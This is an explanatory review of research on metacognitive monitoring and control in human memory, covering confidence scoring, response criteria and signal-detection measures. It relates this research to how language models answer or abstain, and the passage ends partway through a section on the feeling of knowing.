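# Metacognitive monitoring and control in people, and abstention in language models

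## What monitoring and control are, and how they can come apart

Metacognition is judging and regulating one's own thinking and memory. Psychologists divide it into monitoring and control. In monitoring, a supervising system receives information about a mental process, such as a sense of being unsure of a name. In control, that system acts on the process, for example by searching memory for longer or withholding an answer. The two usually work together, but psychologists have found cases in which one works and the other does not. More recently, researchers have looked for similar cases in large language models, which often give a wrong answer when they could have declined to give one.

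*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of several language models that included the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options were Linus Pauling, Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and the correct answer is Sugeno. Suppose a person rules out Linus Pauling and Golden Gate, is unsure between the other two, and says "Tanaka". Suppose a language model computes a probability of 45% for Tanaka and 40% for Sugeno, and prints "Tanaka". Both answers look the same as answers given with certainty. If the test requires an answer, guessing was sensible and the only fault is that the guess was wrong. If "I don't know" was allowed and a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, there was another fault, which could lie in sensing the doubt or in acting on it.

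### The framework of Nelson and Narens

Most researchers who study metacognition use a scheme that the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. It splits cognition into an object level, which carries out tasks such as reading, rehearsing or retrieving a name, and a meta level, which supervises the object level. The terms come from logic, where metamathematics is the study of mathematics itself.

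Information flows in two directions between the object level and the meta level. The meta level monitors by receiving information from the object level, and controls by making the object level start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A speaker learns nothing about the other end of the line by speaking, so a system that controls also needs a separate way to monitor. Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control logically independent, but allow that they may not be independent in an actual mind.

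The meta level must also have a model of the object level that tracks how the work is going. For the award question, this model might be "two candidates, no good reason to prefer either". Nelson and Narens take this requirement from Conant and Ashby, who argued in 1970 that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal. The object level has no model of the meta level, and this asymmetry makes one of them "meta".

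Nelson and Narens also describe mechanisms that lack either monitoring or control. A "spylike" mechanism has information about the system but no power over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history. Another mechanism acts without feedback; an everyday example would be a heater that runs on a timer regardless of the room's temperature. They add a symmetric case, in which two department chairmen tell each other about their departments but neither supervises the other. The spylike mechanism corresponds to a system that registers doubt but answers anyway, and the heater to one that always answers, or always declines, regardless of whether it has the information to answer.

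The scheme is looser than the diagram suggests. In *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, Koriat and Helstrup note that the same mental operation can belong to the object level on one occasion and the meta level on another. They also stress that control depends on goals and beliefs as well as monitoring. Two students may agree on which items are difficult, but one who needs to remember only a few will study the easy ones, while one who wants to learn everything equally well will study the hard ones. An action that seems wrong given monitoring alone is therefore not always a mistake.

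Most work on metacognition assumes that feelings of doubt or knowing affect behaviour, but Koriat, in *Metacognition and Consciousness*, grants that monitoring and control can both happen unconsciously. Researchers can therefore look for them in a machine without first deciding whether it feels anything. Nelson and Narens were cautious even about people's reports of confidence. They treated these reports as an imperfect instrument and measured its distortions by comparing them with what people turned out to know. A language model's confidence ratings should likewise be compared with what the model turns out to know.

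### Four judgments and the decisions they inform

People make different judgments about their memory at different times, and each can inform a different decision.

Before studying, a person can judge how easy an item will be to learn. This *ease-of-learning judgment* helps them plan their study time, and Nelson and Leonesio found in 1988 that people spend longer on the items they expect to be hard. During or after study, a person can make a *judgment of learning*, a prediction of whether they will recall the item later, which helps them decide when to stop studying. In one of the same experiments, Nelson and Leonesio told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall everything. The students recalled 49% on the test. The score alone doesn't show whether they misjudged their learning, which would be a failure of monitoring, or knew they were not ready but got tired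 of studying, which would be a failure of control.

The *feeling of knowing* is the judgment that one knows, or would recognise, an answer one cannot now recall. Researchers disagree on whether it is based directly on the memory or inferred from clues. In the usual test, which Joseph Hart introduced in 1965, people try to recall an answer, rate their feeling of knowing if they cannot, and later try to pick the answer from a list. The feeling informs the decision whether to keep searching, and Nelson and Narens report that people search longer before giving up when it is stronger. A very fast version seems to come before the search, as when a quiz contestant presses the buzzer and only then tries to recall the answer.

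*Retrospective confidence* is a judgment, made after answering, of how likely the answer is to be right. People can also judge an answer before giving it, which helps them decide whether to say it or withhold it. In the simplest account, a person compares their confidence with a threshold, the response criterion, and answers if confidence is higher. Koriat and Goldsmith developed this step into a full model in 1996. The criterion can change without any change in memory. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which people who had taken marijuana gave more wrong answers but recalled as many right ones. Nelson's group found that people at high altitude on Mount Everest gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall.

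Ease-of-learning judgments, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing correlate only weakly, so a person may be good at one and bad at another. Studies of language models use these terms more loosely. For example, *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses "feeling of knowing" for a rating that the model gives before it tries to solve a problem, rather than after failing to recall an answer.

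### Scoring the judgments

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely each level of stated confidence matches the share of answers at that level that are right. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Anna states 60% confidence in every answer, so her calibration is perfect but her resolution is zero. Ben states 95% confidence in each of his six right answers and 85% in each of his four wrong ones. His average confidence is 91%, far above his 60% accuracy, but his ratings perfectly separate his right answers from his wrong ones.

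Suppose Ben and Anna may now withhold answers. If Ben answers only when he is at least 90% sure, he gives six right answers and no wrong ones. If the examiner tells him to answer whenever he is at least 70% sure, he gives all ten, four of them wrong, although his resolution has not changed. No criterion helps Anna, because any criterion makes her answer either everything or nothing. Resolution therefore limits what control can achieve, which is why Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, consider it so important for students taking tests that penalise errors. Calibration matters once somebody else sets the criterion, as when people tell a language model to answer only above some level of confidence.

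Researchers often use two measures of resolution. The *gamma correlation* pairs every right answer with every wrong one. It takes the number of pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence, subtracts the number in which the wrong answer did, and divides by the sum of the two numbers. It ranges from −1 to +1. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ben scores 1 on both. If he had given one of his right answers only 80% confidence, the right answer would have had higher confidence in 20 of his 24 pairs and the wrong answer in the other 4. His gamma would then be (20 − 4)/24, or 0.67, and his AUROC 20/24, or 0.83.

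Gamma and AUROC both depend on more than the accuracy of monitoring. Nelson and Narens recommended gamma partly because they held that a shift in a person's general level of confidence would not change its expected value. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, cite later simulations in which it did. Gamma also depends on how the ratings are grouped. In a worked example by Higham and Higham, the same fifty judgments yield a gamma of .904, .915 or .932 when sorted into ten, five or two bins. AUROC is not affected by general confidence in this way, but it tends to rise when the task gets easier, so two people or two models can differ in AUROC just because one of them is better at the task.

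### How a language model answers or abstains

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To compute the probabilities, the network produces long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Researchers can read and alter these numbers, which are called internal activations.

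Confidence can therefore be measured in several ways. Kumaran and colleagues measured *output-probability confidence* from the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" directly after the word "Answer:". In a separate run, they measured *verbal confidence* by showing each model its own answer and asking it to choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They also looked for signs of confidence in the activations just before the answer. These measures can disagree. Raw output probabilities can also be badly calibrated, so Kumaran and colleagues rescaled them using 1,000 spare questions. The rescaling corrects calibration but doesn't affect resolution, because it keeps the probabilities in the same order.

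Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this stage produces errors even when the text contains none, because some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern the model can learn. In post-training, developers use human raters or automatic checks to score the model's responses, then adjust the network to make high-scoring responses more likely.

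Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns a quarter of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This suggests that the model's probabilities were spread over many days of the year. If so, the model answered even though its probabilities contained a sign that the answer was likely to be wrong.

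Post-training can affect both monitoring and control. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on human feedback damaged the confidence signal of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by worsening the calibration of its answer probabilities. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that training which rewards right final answers typically improves a model's mathematics but weakens its abstention. Weaker abstention is a change in control, whether or not the model's confidence also changed.

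A model can abstain in several ways. It can write "I don't know", or choose an extra option, such as the fifth choice that Kumaran and colleagues added to their original four. It can also take back an answer it has already given, or ask for a hint before trying.

How well the psychologists' scheme fits such a system is an open question. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* treats the model's attempts at a problem as the object level, and its self-ratings and a learned decision rule together as the meta level. It describes this as a working translation, not a literal model of human memory. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. In particular, it is debatable whether a token's probability counts as monitoring, since it is part of producing the answer.

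### The four combinations

Monitoring and control can each work or fail. Control can fail because decisions to answer or withhold do not follow confidence (low control sensitivity), or because they do follow it but the criterion for answering is too high or too low. The table assumes an observer who can see the answers, the abstentions and some separate measure of confidence.

| Monitoring | Control | What the observer sees |
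|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Confidence is higher for right answers, and most of the withheld answers would have been wrong. |
| Works | Fails | Confidence is higher for right answers, but doubtful answers come out along with the rest, or sound ones stay back. |
| Fails | Works | Decisions follow confidence closely, but confidence is no guide to what is right, so wrong answers come out with conviction. |
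| Fails | Fails | Confidence says little about what is right, and decisions pay little attention to it. |

The rows are hard to tell apart without the separate measure of confidence. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 language models on 524 questions. In most of the tasks, each model had to answer and then say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39 percentage points, so its decisions partly distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, and scored close to zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, including those on four tasks where every answer it gave was right.

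The five models that kept every answer are consistent with monitoring without control, as Cacioli says, but they are equally consistent with no monitoring. The score is based on decisions to keep or withdraw answers, so it would be near zero both for a model with no useful signal of its errors and for one that has the signal but doesn't use it.

Payoffs can also make good control look like poor control. In another task, the models could answer directly for full credit or ask for a hint and earn half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli counts as monitoring without regulation. But the model was right on about nine questions in ten. Asking for a hint raises the expected score only when the chance of being right without it is below a half, so answering almost everything directly may have been good control.

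Failed monitoring and failed control are hardest to tell apart when they produce the same confident wrong answer, and this case matters most to anyone relying on the answers. Suppose two people are asked for the capital of Australia and both retrieve Sydney. The first has a doubt, ignores it and says "Sydney". The second also says "Sydney", but has no doubt because the name came at once and felt right. The first person's monitoring worked but their control failed, while the second person's control worked but their monitoring failed. A heavier penalty for errors might make the first person hold back, but it would do little for the second, who sees no risk of being wrong.

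## How people decide whether to give an answer or withhold it

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, broke the decision to answer into steps and tested this account on students who won or lost money depending on their answers. Researchers have since fitted a similar two-stage model to language models.

### From question to answer

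Suppose somebody asks a student who composed the "Unfinished Symphony". She searches her memory, settles on Schubert as the best candidate, and judges that answer 70% likely to be right. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, monitoring produces this estimate, which they call the assessed probability. The student also has a response criterion, which depends on what she would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. She says "Schubert" if her criterion is 60%, but "I don't know" if it is 80%. When nothing plausible comes to mind, her best candidate is a wild guess with an assessed probability of zero.

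The model deliberately leaves open how memory search works and what the assessed probability depends on, so it applies to both open and multiple-choice questions. It assumes that people cannot retrieve more by trying harder. Koriat and Goldsmith cite studies in which people who earned money for each right answer recalled no more than people who earned nothing. If this assumption holds, the student can make her answers more reliable only by leaving some out, and some of those may have been right.

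Koriat and Goldsmith use two scores. *Quantity* is the share of all questions that a person answers correctly. *Accuracy* is the share of the person's answers that are correct. In one of their examples, five people were present at an event, and a witness names three of them and nobody else. Her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she adds a fourth person who was not there, her quantity stays at 60% but her accuracy falls to 75%. On a forced-report test, the two scores are always equal because every question gets an answer.

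A person's scores on a free-report test depend partly on how many right answers she can retrieve, which a forced-report test measures. They also depend on her monitoring effectiveness (the resolution of her assessed probabilities), her control sensitivity (how closely her decisions follow those probabilities) and where she sets the criterion. Many models of memory assume that people's decisions follow their assessed probabilities closely, but Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, let control sensitivity vary from person to person, so researchers have to measure it. They also extended the model to people who give a vaguer answer, such as "an Austrian composer", instead of withholding one.

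### Where the criterion should be

Suppose a right answer gains *g* points, a wrong answer loses *l* points and silence earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* points on average. This is more than zero, and so better than silence, when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the best criterion for answering is a confidence of 0.50. If a wrong answer loses ten times as many, the best criterion is 10/11, or about 0.91. If wrong answers lose nothing, as on most tests of language models, it is zero and a person should always answer. If a right answer gains *g* points, a wrong one loses *l*, and withholding an answer gains *s*, the best criterion rises to (*l* + *s*)/(*g* + *l*).

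The rule works only if *p* is the real chance of being right. Suppose a person is 95% sure of a set of answers, but only 70% of them are right. With a tenfold penalty, she will give them because 0.95 is above the criterion of 0.91, and she will lose 2.3 points per answer on average. She loses points because she is poorly calibrated, not because her criterion is wrong. The rule also applies only if she wants the highest average score. A student who needs one more point to pass an exam may reasonably take a gamble that the rule forbids.

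### Ten answers and four ways to choose among them

Suppose a person has ten candidate answers, with confidence of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. She is perfectly calibrated, so an answer she holds with 0.75 confidence is right three times in four. On average, five of her ten candidates are right. The table shows her average results under four policies, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of either one point or ten for a wrong one.

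| Answers she gives | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Quantity | Points (penalty 1) | Points (penalty 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| The five above 0.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 75% | 37.5% | 2.5 | −8.75 |
| The one above 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Five at random | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50% | 25% | 0 | −22.5 |

Each of the two criteria earns the most points under the penalty it was made for. The last row shows failed control with intact monitoring. The person who picks five answers at random has the same candidates and the same well-calibrated confidence as the person who picks the five above 0.50, but only half of her answers are right because she doesn't use her confidence to choose them.

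Failed monitoring can produce the same score. Suppose another person also gives the five answers with confidence above 0.50, but each of her candidates has an even chance of being right, however confident she is. On average, she too gets half of her five answers right. To tell the two people apart, a researcher needs their confidence in every candidate, including those they withheld. Confidence predicts which candidates are right only for the person who chooses at random, and it predicts which ones are given only for the other person.

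The table also shows that gaining accuracy requires giving up more quantity as the criterion rises. Moving from all ten answers to the five above 0.50 raises accuracy by 25 percentage points and lowers quantity by 12.5 points. Moving on to the single answer above 0.91 raises accuracy by only another 20 points and lowers quantity by 28 points, because most of the four answers she now drops are right. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern in simulations, and also found that the loss of quantity shrinks as resolution improves. Ben's perfect resolution, for example, let him drop every wrong answer without losing a right one.

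### What students did when errors cost money

In their first experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Thirty-six students had to recall the answers, and 35 chose from five options, which psychologists call a recognition test. In the first phase, students had to answer every question and rate the probability that each answer was right. In the second phase, they took the same test again but could skip questions. One group earned one shekel (about 50 cents at the time) for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, based on a random sample of 15 questions. The other group earned one shekel for each right answer but lost ten for each wrong one, and all their answers counted.

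| Format | Forced report: accuracy and quantity | Free report, penalty 1: accuracy | Free report, penalty 1: quantity | Free report, penalty 10: accuracy | Free report, penalty 10: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Recognition | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

When students were free to skip questions, their accuracy increased greatly, but they also gave fewer right answers. This is strong evidence because it compares the same students with and without that option. Only 1.1% of their answers differed between the phases, so the improvement did not come from finding better answers.

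The heavier penalty increased accuracy further, but its effect on quantity is harder to see. In recall, the students who faced it even gave slightly more right answers, but by chance they also knew more to begin with, scoring 57.3% in the forced phase against 52.5% for the other group. When Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference, the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. The drop in quantity therefore depends on a statistical adjustment, but there was also a drop in an experiment they published in 1994, in which some students lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. A quarter of these students made no errors, and as a group their accuracy was 15 points higher than under an even penalty and their quantity 13 points lower.

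The confidence ratings show that the students managed this by monitoring their knowledge well and volunteering the answers they were confident in. Average confidence was 50% in recall, where 47% of the answers were right, and 67% in recognition, where 64% were right. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.87 in recall and 0.68 in recognition. The gamma between confidence and the decision to volunteer an answer was higher, at 0.97 and 0.93. Average confidence was 89% for volunteered answers and 29% for withheld ones. The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better guide, as Koriat and Goldsmith suggest.

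Gamma was lower for recognition because even a blind guess among five options is right one time in five, so nobody can be certain that a guess is wrong. In recall, people more often know whether they know the answer. Students tested on recall gave 58% of their ratings at the very top or bottom of the scale, compared with 46% for those tested on recognition. This helps explain why the option to skip reduced the number of right answers more in recognition than in recall.

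A high gamma between confidence and volunteering doesn't show whether the criterion is set at the right level. A student who answers only when she is certain and one who answers whenever she is at least 10% sure can both have a gamma of 1. To estimate each student's criterion, Koriat and Goldsmith tried every confidence rating the student had used as a possible cut-off and kept the one that reproduced the most decisions. These cut-offs reproduced 92% of all decisions. The estimated criterion averaged 0.61 with the even penalty, where the best value is 0.50, and 0.84 with the tenfold penalty, where the best value is 0.91.

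So the students adjusted in the right direction, but apparently not far enough. The exact figures are doubtful because several neighbouring cut-offs usually fitted a student's decisions equally well, and Koriat and Goldsmith took the highest. The students with the even penalty may therefore have been closer to 0.50 than they seem, while the same correction would put the students with the tenfold penalty even further below 0.91. But the experimenters had promised that nobody would have to pay for losses. On average, recall students with the tenfold penalty gave about 23 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones, a net loss of about two shekels. A student who suspects that her winnings are already gone risks nothing by guessing again, so 0.91 may be too strict a standard for this group.

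### Confident about the wrong answers

In the first experiment, confidence was a good guide to which answers were right, so students who followed it did well. In the second, Koriat and Goldsmith made confidence unreliable and kept everything else the same. They gave 30 students a recall test of 90 questions, in which students gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Thirty questions were ordinary, thirty were deceptive, and thirty were so difficult that most people retrieve no answer. Deceptive questions lead many people to confidently retrieve a wrong answer, such as Mozart or Beethoven as the composer of the "Unfinished Symphony".

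| Measure | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Right answers, forced report | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gamma, confidence and volunteering | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated criterion | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy, free report | 75.0% | 21.0% |
| Quantity, free report | 22.3% | 7.6% |

The students were as confident about the deceptive questions as about the ordinary ones, and they used about the same criterion. They needed 50% accuracy to break even but reached 21% on the deceptive questions, so they would have earned more by skipping all of them. Their monitoring failed, but their control still worked, although it weakened slightly, with a statistically significant drop in gamma from 0.95 to 0.88. Koriat and Goldsmith had not expected this drop, and they speculate that confidence in the deceptive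 answers was less stable between the two phases.

Deceptive questions are also harder, and difficulty alone might have lowered the accuracy. To check this, Koriat and Goldsmith combined 12 ordinary questions with 18 very difficult ones. Students got 11.2% of this mixture right under forced report, almost exactly as on the deceptive questions. When they could skip questions, their accuracy rose to 63.0% and their quantity fell only to 8.6%. People who know very little can therefore still give mostly right answers if they can tell which of their answers are right. This is fairly easy when nothing comes to mind, as with most of the difficult questions, so the mixture differs from the deceptive set in more than one way. But the added difference is in how easy the answers are to monitor, which is what the experiment was about.

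In the first experiment, confidence and correctness went together, so the results could not show whether people's decisions to answer followed confidence or correctness. On the deceptive questions, confidence did not track correctness, and the decisions followed confidence. This does not prove that confidence causes the decision, because something else, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, could raise both the confidence rating and the willingness to answer.

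### Higham's signal-detection alternative

Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, studied the same decision with signal detection theory, a framework for how people tell a faint signal from noise. In its usual form, called type 1, the experimenter decides what counts as a signal, such as the words that were on a list in a memory test. Higham used the type-2 form, in which a person's right answers are the signal and their wrong answers are the noise. Every candidate answer feels correct to some degree. Right answers tend to feel more correct than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The person sets a criterion on this scale and gives the answers above it.

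Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of a person's right candidates that she gives, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of her wrong candidates that she gives. If the feelings for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

is the distance between their peaks, where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It measures resolution. The person who gave the five of her ten answers above 0.50 has a hit rate of 3.75/5, or 0.75, and a false-alarm rate of 1.25/5, or 0.25. Her *d′* is about 1.35.

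Higham ran two experiments with questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a college entrance exam. People lost either 0.25 or 4 points for a wrong answer, so the best criterion was 0.20 or 0.80, respectively. He also collected best guesses for the questions that people chose not to answer, because calculating *H* and *F* requires every candidate answer. One practical advantage of his method over Koriat and Goldsmith's is that it does not need confidence ratings.

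In the second experiment, Higham did collect ratings, and he used them to study people's uncertainty. Many exams use a small penalty for wrong answers, meant to cancel the benefit of guessing. On a question with five options, a blind guess gains one point a fifth of the time and loses 0.25 points otherwise, which averages out at zero. Such penalties are based on the idea that students either know an answer or guess blindly. Higham found that this all-or-nothing account did not fit the ratings, and that two overlapping bell curves described them better. Students often have partial knowledge, so an answer they leave out may have had a better than even chance of earning points.

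Another thing the method offers is an estimate of how many questions a particular person should skip. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, explain how this works. If *f* is the share of all candidates that are right and each wrong answer costs *l* points, the average score per question is

*fH* − *l*(1 − *f*)*F*.

If *f* and *d′* are held fixed and the criterion varies, the scores form a curve that Higham calls a bias profile. The curve peaks at the share of questions a student should skip to get the highest score. In one example, *d′* is 1.25 and a wrong answer loses one point. A student who has the right candidate answer for half the questions should skip 50% of them, which gives her 0.23 points per question, compared with zero if she answers everything. A student who has the right candidate for 85% of the questions should skip 5%, which raises her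 score only from 0.70 to 0.72.

At the peak of the curve, an answer that only just passes the criterion has a probability of exactly *l*/(1 + *l*) of being right, which matches the payoff rule. Higham's method and Koriat and Goldsmith's therefore yield the same criterion for a person whose confidence is calibrated.

People do not follow that advice very well. Arnold and colleagues gave 24 students in Southampton three true-or-false tests, with one point for a right answer and a loss of one for a wrong answer. The students had to answer every question but could mark an answer as a guess so that it did not count. They marked 32% of their answers as guesses, though marking 12% would have given the best score. They averaged 0.43 points per question, less than the 0.45 they would have scored with every answer counted. After the experimenters told them how many answers to mark, they changed some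 of their marks and averaged 0.48. They were told this after each test, but it did not help them do better on the next one.

Higham and Arnold (2007), in *How many questions should I answer?*, had already found the same excess caution in real exams. Their students left out 25% of their answers on average, when leaving out 10% would have been best. Those exams still gave a quarter of a point for a right answer marked as a guess, which may have encouraged caution, but the Southampton students had no such bonus. Koriat and Goldsmith's students with the even penalty also seem to have been somewhat too cautious.

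### Does a change in confidence belong to monitoring or to control?

Students may be too cautious because they underestimate how likely their answers are to be right, which is an error of monitoring. Or they may judge the chances correctly but demand too much certainty before answering, which is an error in the criterion. Arnold and colleagues use "underconfidence" to mean only that people leave out too many answers. In the true-or-false tests, students rated their confidence from 1 to 6, which can't be compared directly with the percentage of right answers.

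The two methods separate monitoring from control differently, and this became the main point of dispute between their authors. Higham objected in *Accuracy discrimination and type-2 signal detection theory* (2011) that Koriat and Goldsmith's estimate of the criterion depends on the numbers people use to express confidence. Goldsmith replied in the same book with *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* (2011).

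Suppose a student answers whenever she rates her confidence at 80% or more. After learning how many of her answers were wrong, she writes 60% where she would once have written 80%, but still gives the same answers. By Koriat and Goldsmith's method, she is now less confident and has lowered her criterion to match. By Higham's method, she has only changed how she uses the rating scale. Higham's 2007 study found a similar pattern in people who had received feedback, and he thought it more likely that they had changed how they used the scale. Goldsmith found it hard to see why feedback would change people's ratings but not their confidence. He thought they had become less sure and then relaxed their criterion to avoid skipping too many questions. The study did not provide the average confidence scores that would have helped to decide between these explanations, and Goldsmith accepts that the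 choice is a matter of judgment.

Suppose that misleading information makes a witness surer of everything she remembers, right or wrong, while her criterion stays at 80%. More of her memories pass the criterion, so she reports more of them. Koriat and Goldsmith's method correctly indicates that she has become overconfident and that her criterion is unchanged. Higham's method, taken at face value, indicates that her criterion has dropped, as if she had become more willing to risk an error. Goldsmith argues that this case is more common than one in which only the way people turn confidence into numbers changes. Psychologists know several ways to make people confident of false memories, but he could think of few that would produce only the other change.

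If people have only relabelled their confidence, the estimated criterion and their overconfidence (their average confidence relative to their accuracy) must move in the same direction. If the criterion falls and overconfidence doesn't, relabelling alone cannot be the cause. If both fall, either explanation is possible. Higham, Zawadzka and Hanczakowski (2016), in *Internal Mapping and Its Impact*, argue that calibration compares people's ratings with their performance but ignores how they assigned a rating to each level of feeling.

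Goldsmith's other objection matters more for telling failed control from failed monitoring. Signal detection theory assumes that people decide by comparing their evidence with a criterion, so it has no separate measure of control sensitivity. The person who gives five of her ten answers at random gives half of her right candidates and half of her wrong ones, so *H* and *F* are both 0.50 and her *d′* is zero. Her decisions alone suggest that she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, although her confidence separates them as well as before. Ratings like those in Higham's second experiment would show that her monitoring is intact. Cacioli's main score for language models, which equals *H* − *F*, has the same limitation.

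University students' decisions to answer or withhold are a fair guide to their confidence. Goldsmith reports that the gamma correlation between the two often averages 0.95 or more. The difference between confidence and decisions matters much more in groups with lower control sensitivity, such as some people with schizophrenia.

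## Where the feeling of knowing comes from, and when it misleads

Students who named Mozart as the composer of the "Unfinished Symphony" answered because they were confident, but they were wrong. To explain such errors, we need to know what produces the feeling of knowing. Psychologists have mostly studied this feeling in people who cannot recall the answer, because then it cannot come from inspecting the answer itself.

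### Hart's test and the inner directory

Suppose a person cannot recall the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. She says whether she expects to recognise it, then tries to pick "Andorra" from a list. If her feeling of knowing is informative, she will pick right answers more often when she expected to recognise them. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested 22 people this way in one experiment and 16 in another, and found their judgments fairly accurate. Later studies mostly agree that the feeling predicts recognition better than chance but far from perfectly.

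Hart thought that people have a monitor that directly detects whether an answer is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the files so that nobody has to open them to learn what is there. Such a monitor would keep people from searching for things they never learned and from relearning what they already know. Because it would work separately from retrieval, it could register that "Andorra" is in memory even while the person can only think of "Liechtenstein".

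The rival view is that people infer from clues that they know the answer. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) listed twelve possible mechanisms and classified each as direct access or inference.

Koriat also found a flaw in the usual version of Hart's test. Experimenters asked for the judgment only when recall had failed, and they counted wrong answers as failures. If someone wrongly answers "Liechtenstein" and is then asked whether she would recognise the correct answer, she learns from the question that it isn't Liechtenstein, so her judgment depends partly on the experimenter's knowledge.

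### Familiar questions and fast decisions

Lynne Reder proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from the question, and that people expect to know the answer if the question's terms are familiar. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) tested this with two-digit addition and multiplication problems, some of which they repeated many times. People had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. If they chose to retrieve it, they had 1.4 seconds to start answering, which was too little time to calculate. If they chose to calculate it, they had 20 seconds.

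People usually chose well between retrieving an answer and calculating it, but Reder and Ritter could mislead them by switching the operator in a familiar problem. For example, people who had seen 25 + 39 several times might then get 25 × 39. They were as likely to choose retrieval for these switched problems as for the originals, although they had never learned the new answers.

Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. They compared retrieval with calculation in 19 people, after excluding nine who never retrieved a right answer in time and seven whose recordings had technical problems. As people saw a problem more often, they chose retrieval more often and succeeded more often. Their choices had an average *d′* of 2.17, where zero would mean that the choices did not predict success.

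Only 20% to 45% of the retrieval attempts succeeded, depending on the stage of the session. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation only five, so trying to retrieve was the better choice whenever the chance of success was above one in ten. Choosing "retrieve" therefore shows that a person thought success was possible, but she may have thought it unlikely, so the low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that people were overconfident.

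People also decide quickly whether they are likely to know an answer. In experiments with general-knowledge questions that Reder published in 1987, they made this decision in considerably less time than they needed to begin answering. When people simply answered a question, the time they took equaled the time to make this decision plus the time to answer afterwards. This suggests that people make the decision even when nobody asks them to. The decision is an act of control because it determines whether a search of memory starts at all.

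The speed alone does not prove that people judge before they retrieve, because a yes-or-no response may take less preparation than a spoken name. Another possible explanation for the results on the switched problems is that people mistook 25 × 39 for the old problem, began to retrieve 64, and took this as a sign that they knew the answer.

In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Twenty-five students chose whether to retrieve or calculate the answer to each problem. Some problems appeared repeatedly, but five times in seven the screen went blank as soon as the students had chosen, before they could answer. These problems became familiar while their answers stayed weak in memory. If the choice depended on some answer coming to mind, the students should rarely have chosen retrieval for them. Instead,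 the choice followed familiarity with the problem, and a second experiment found the same when people had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

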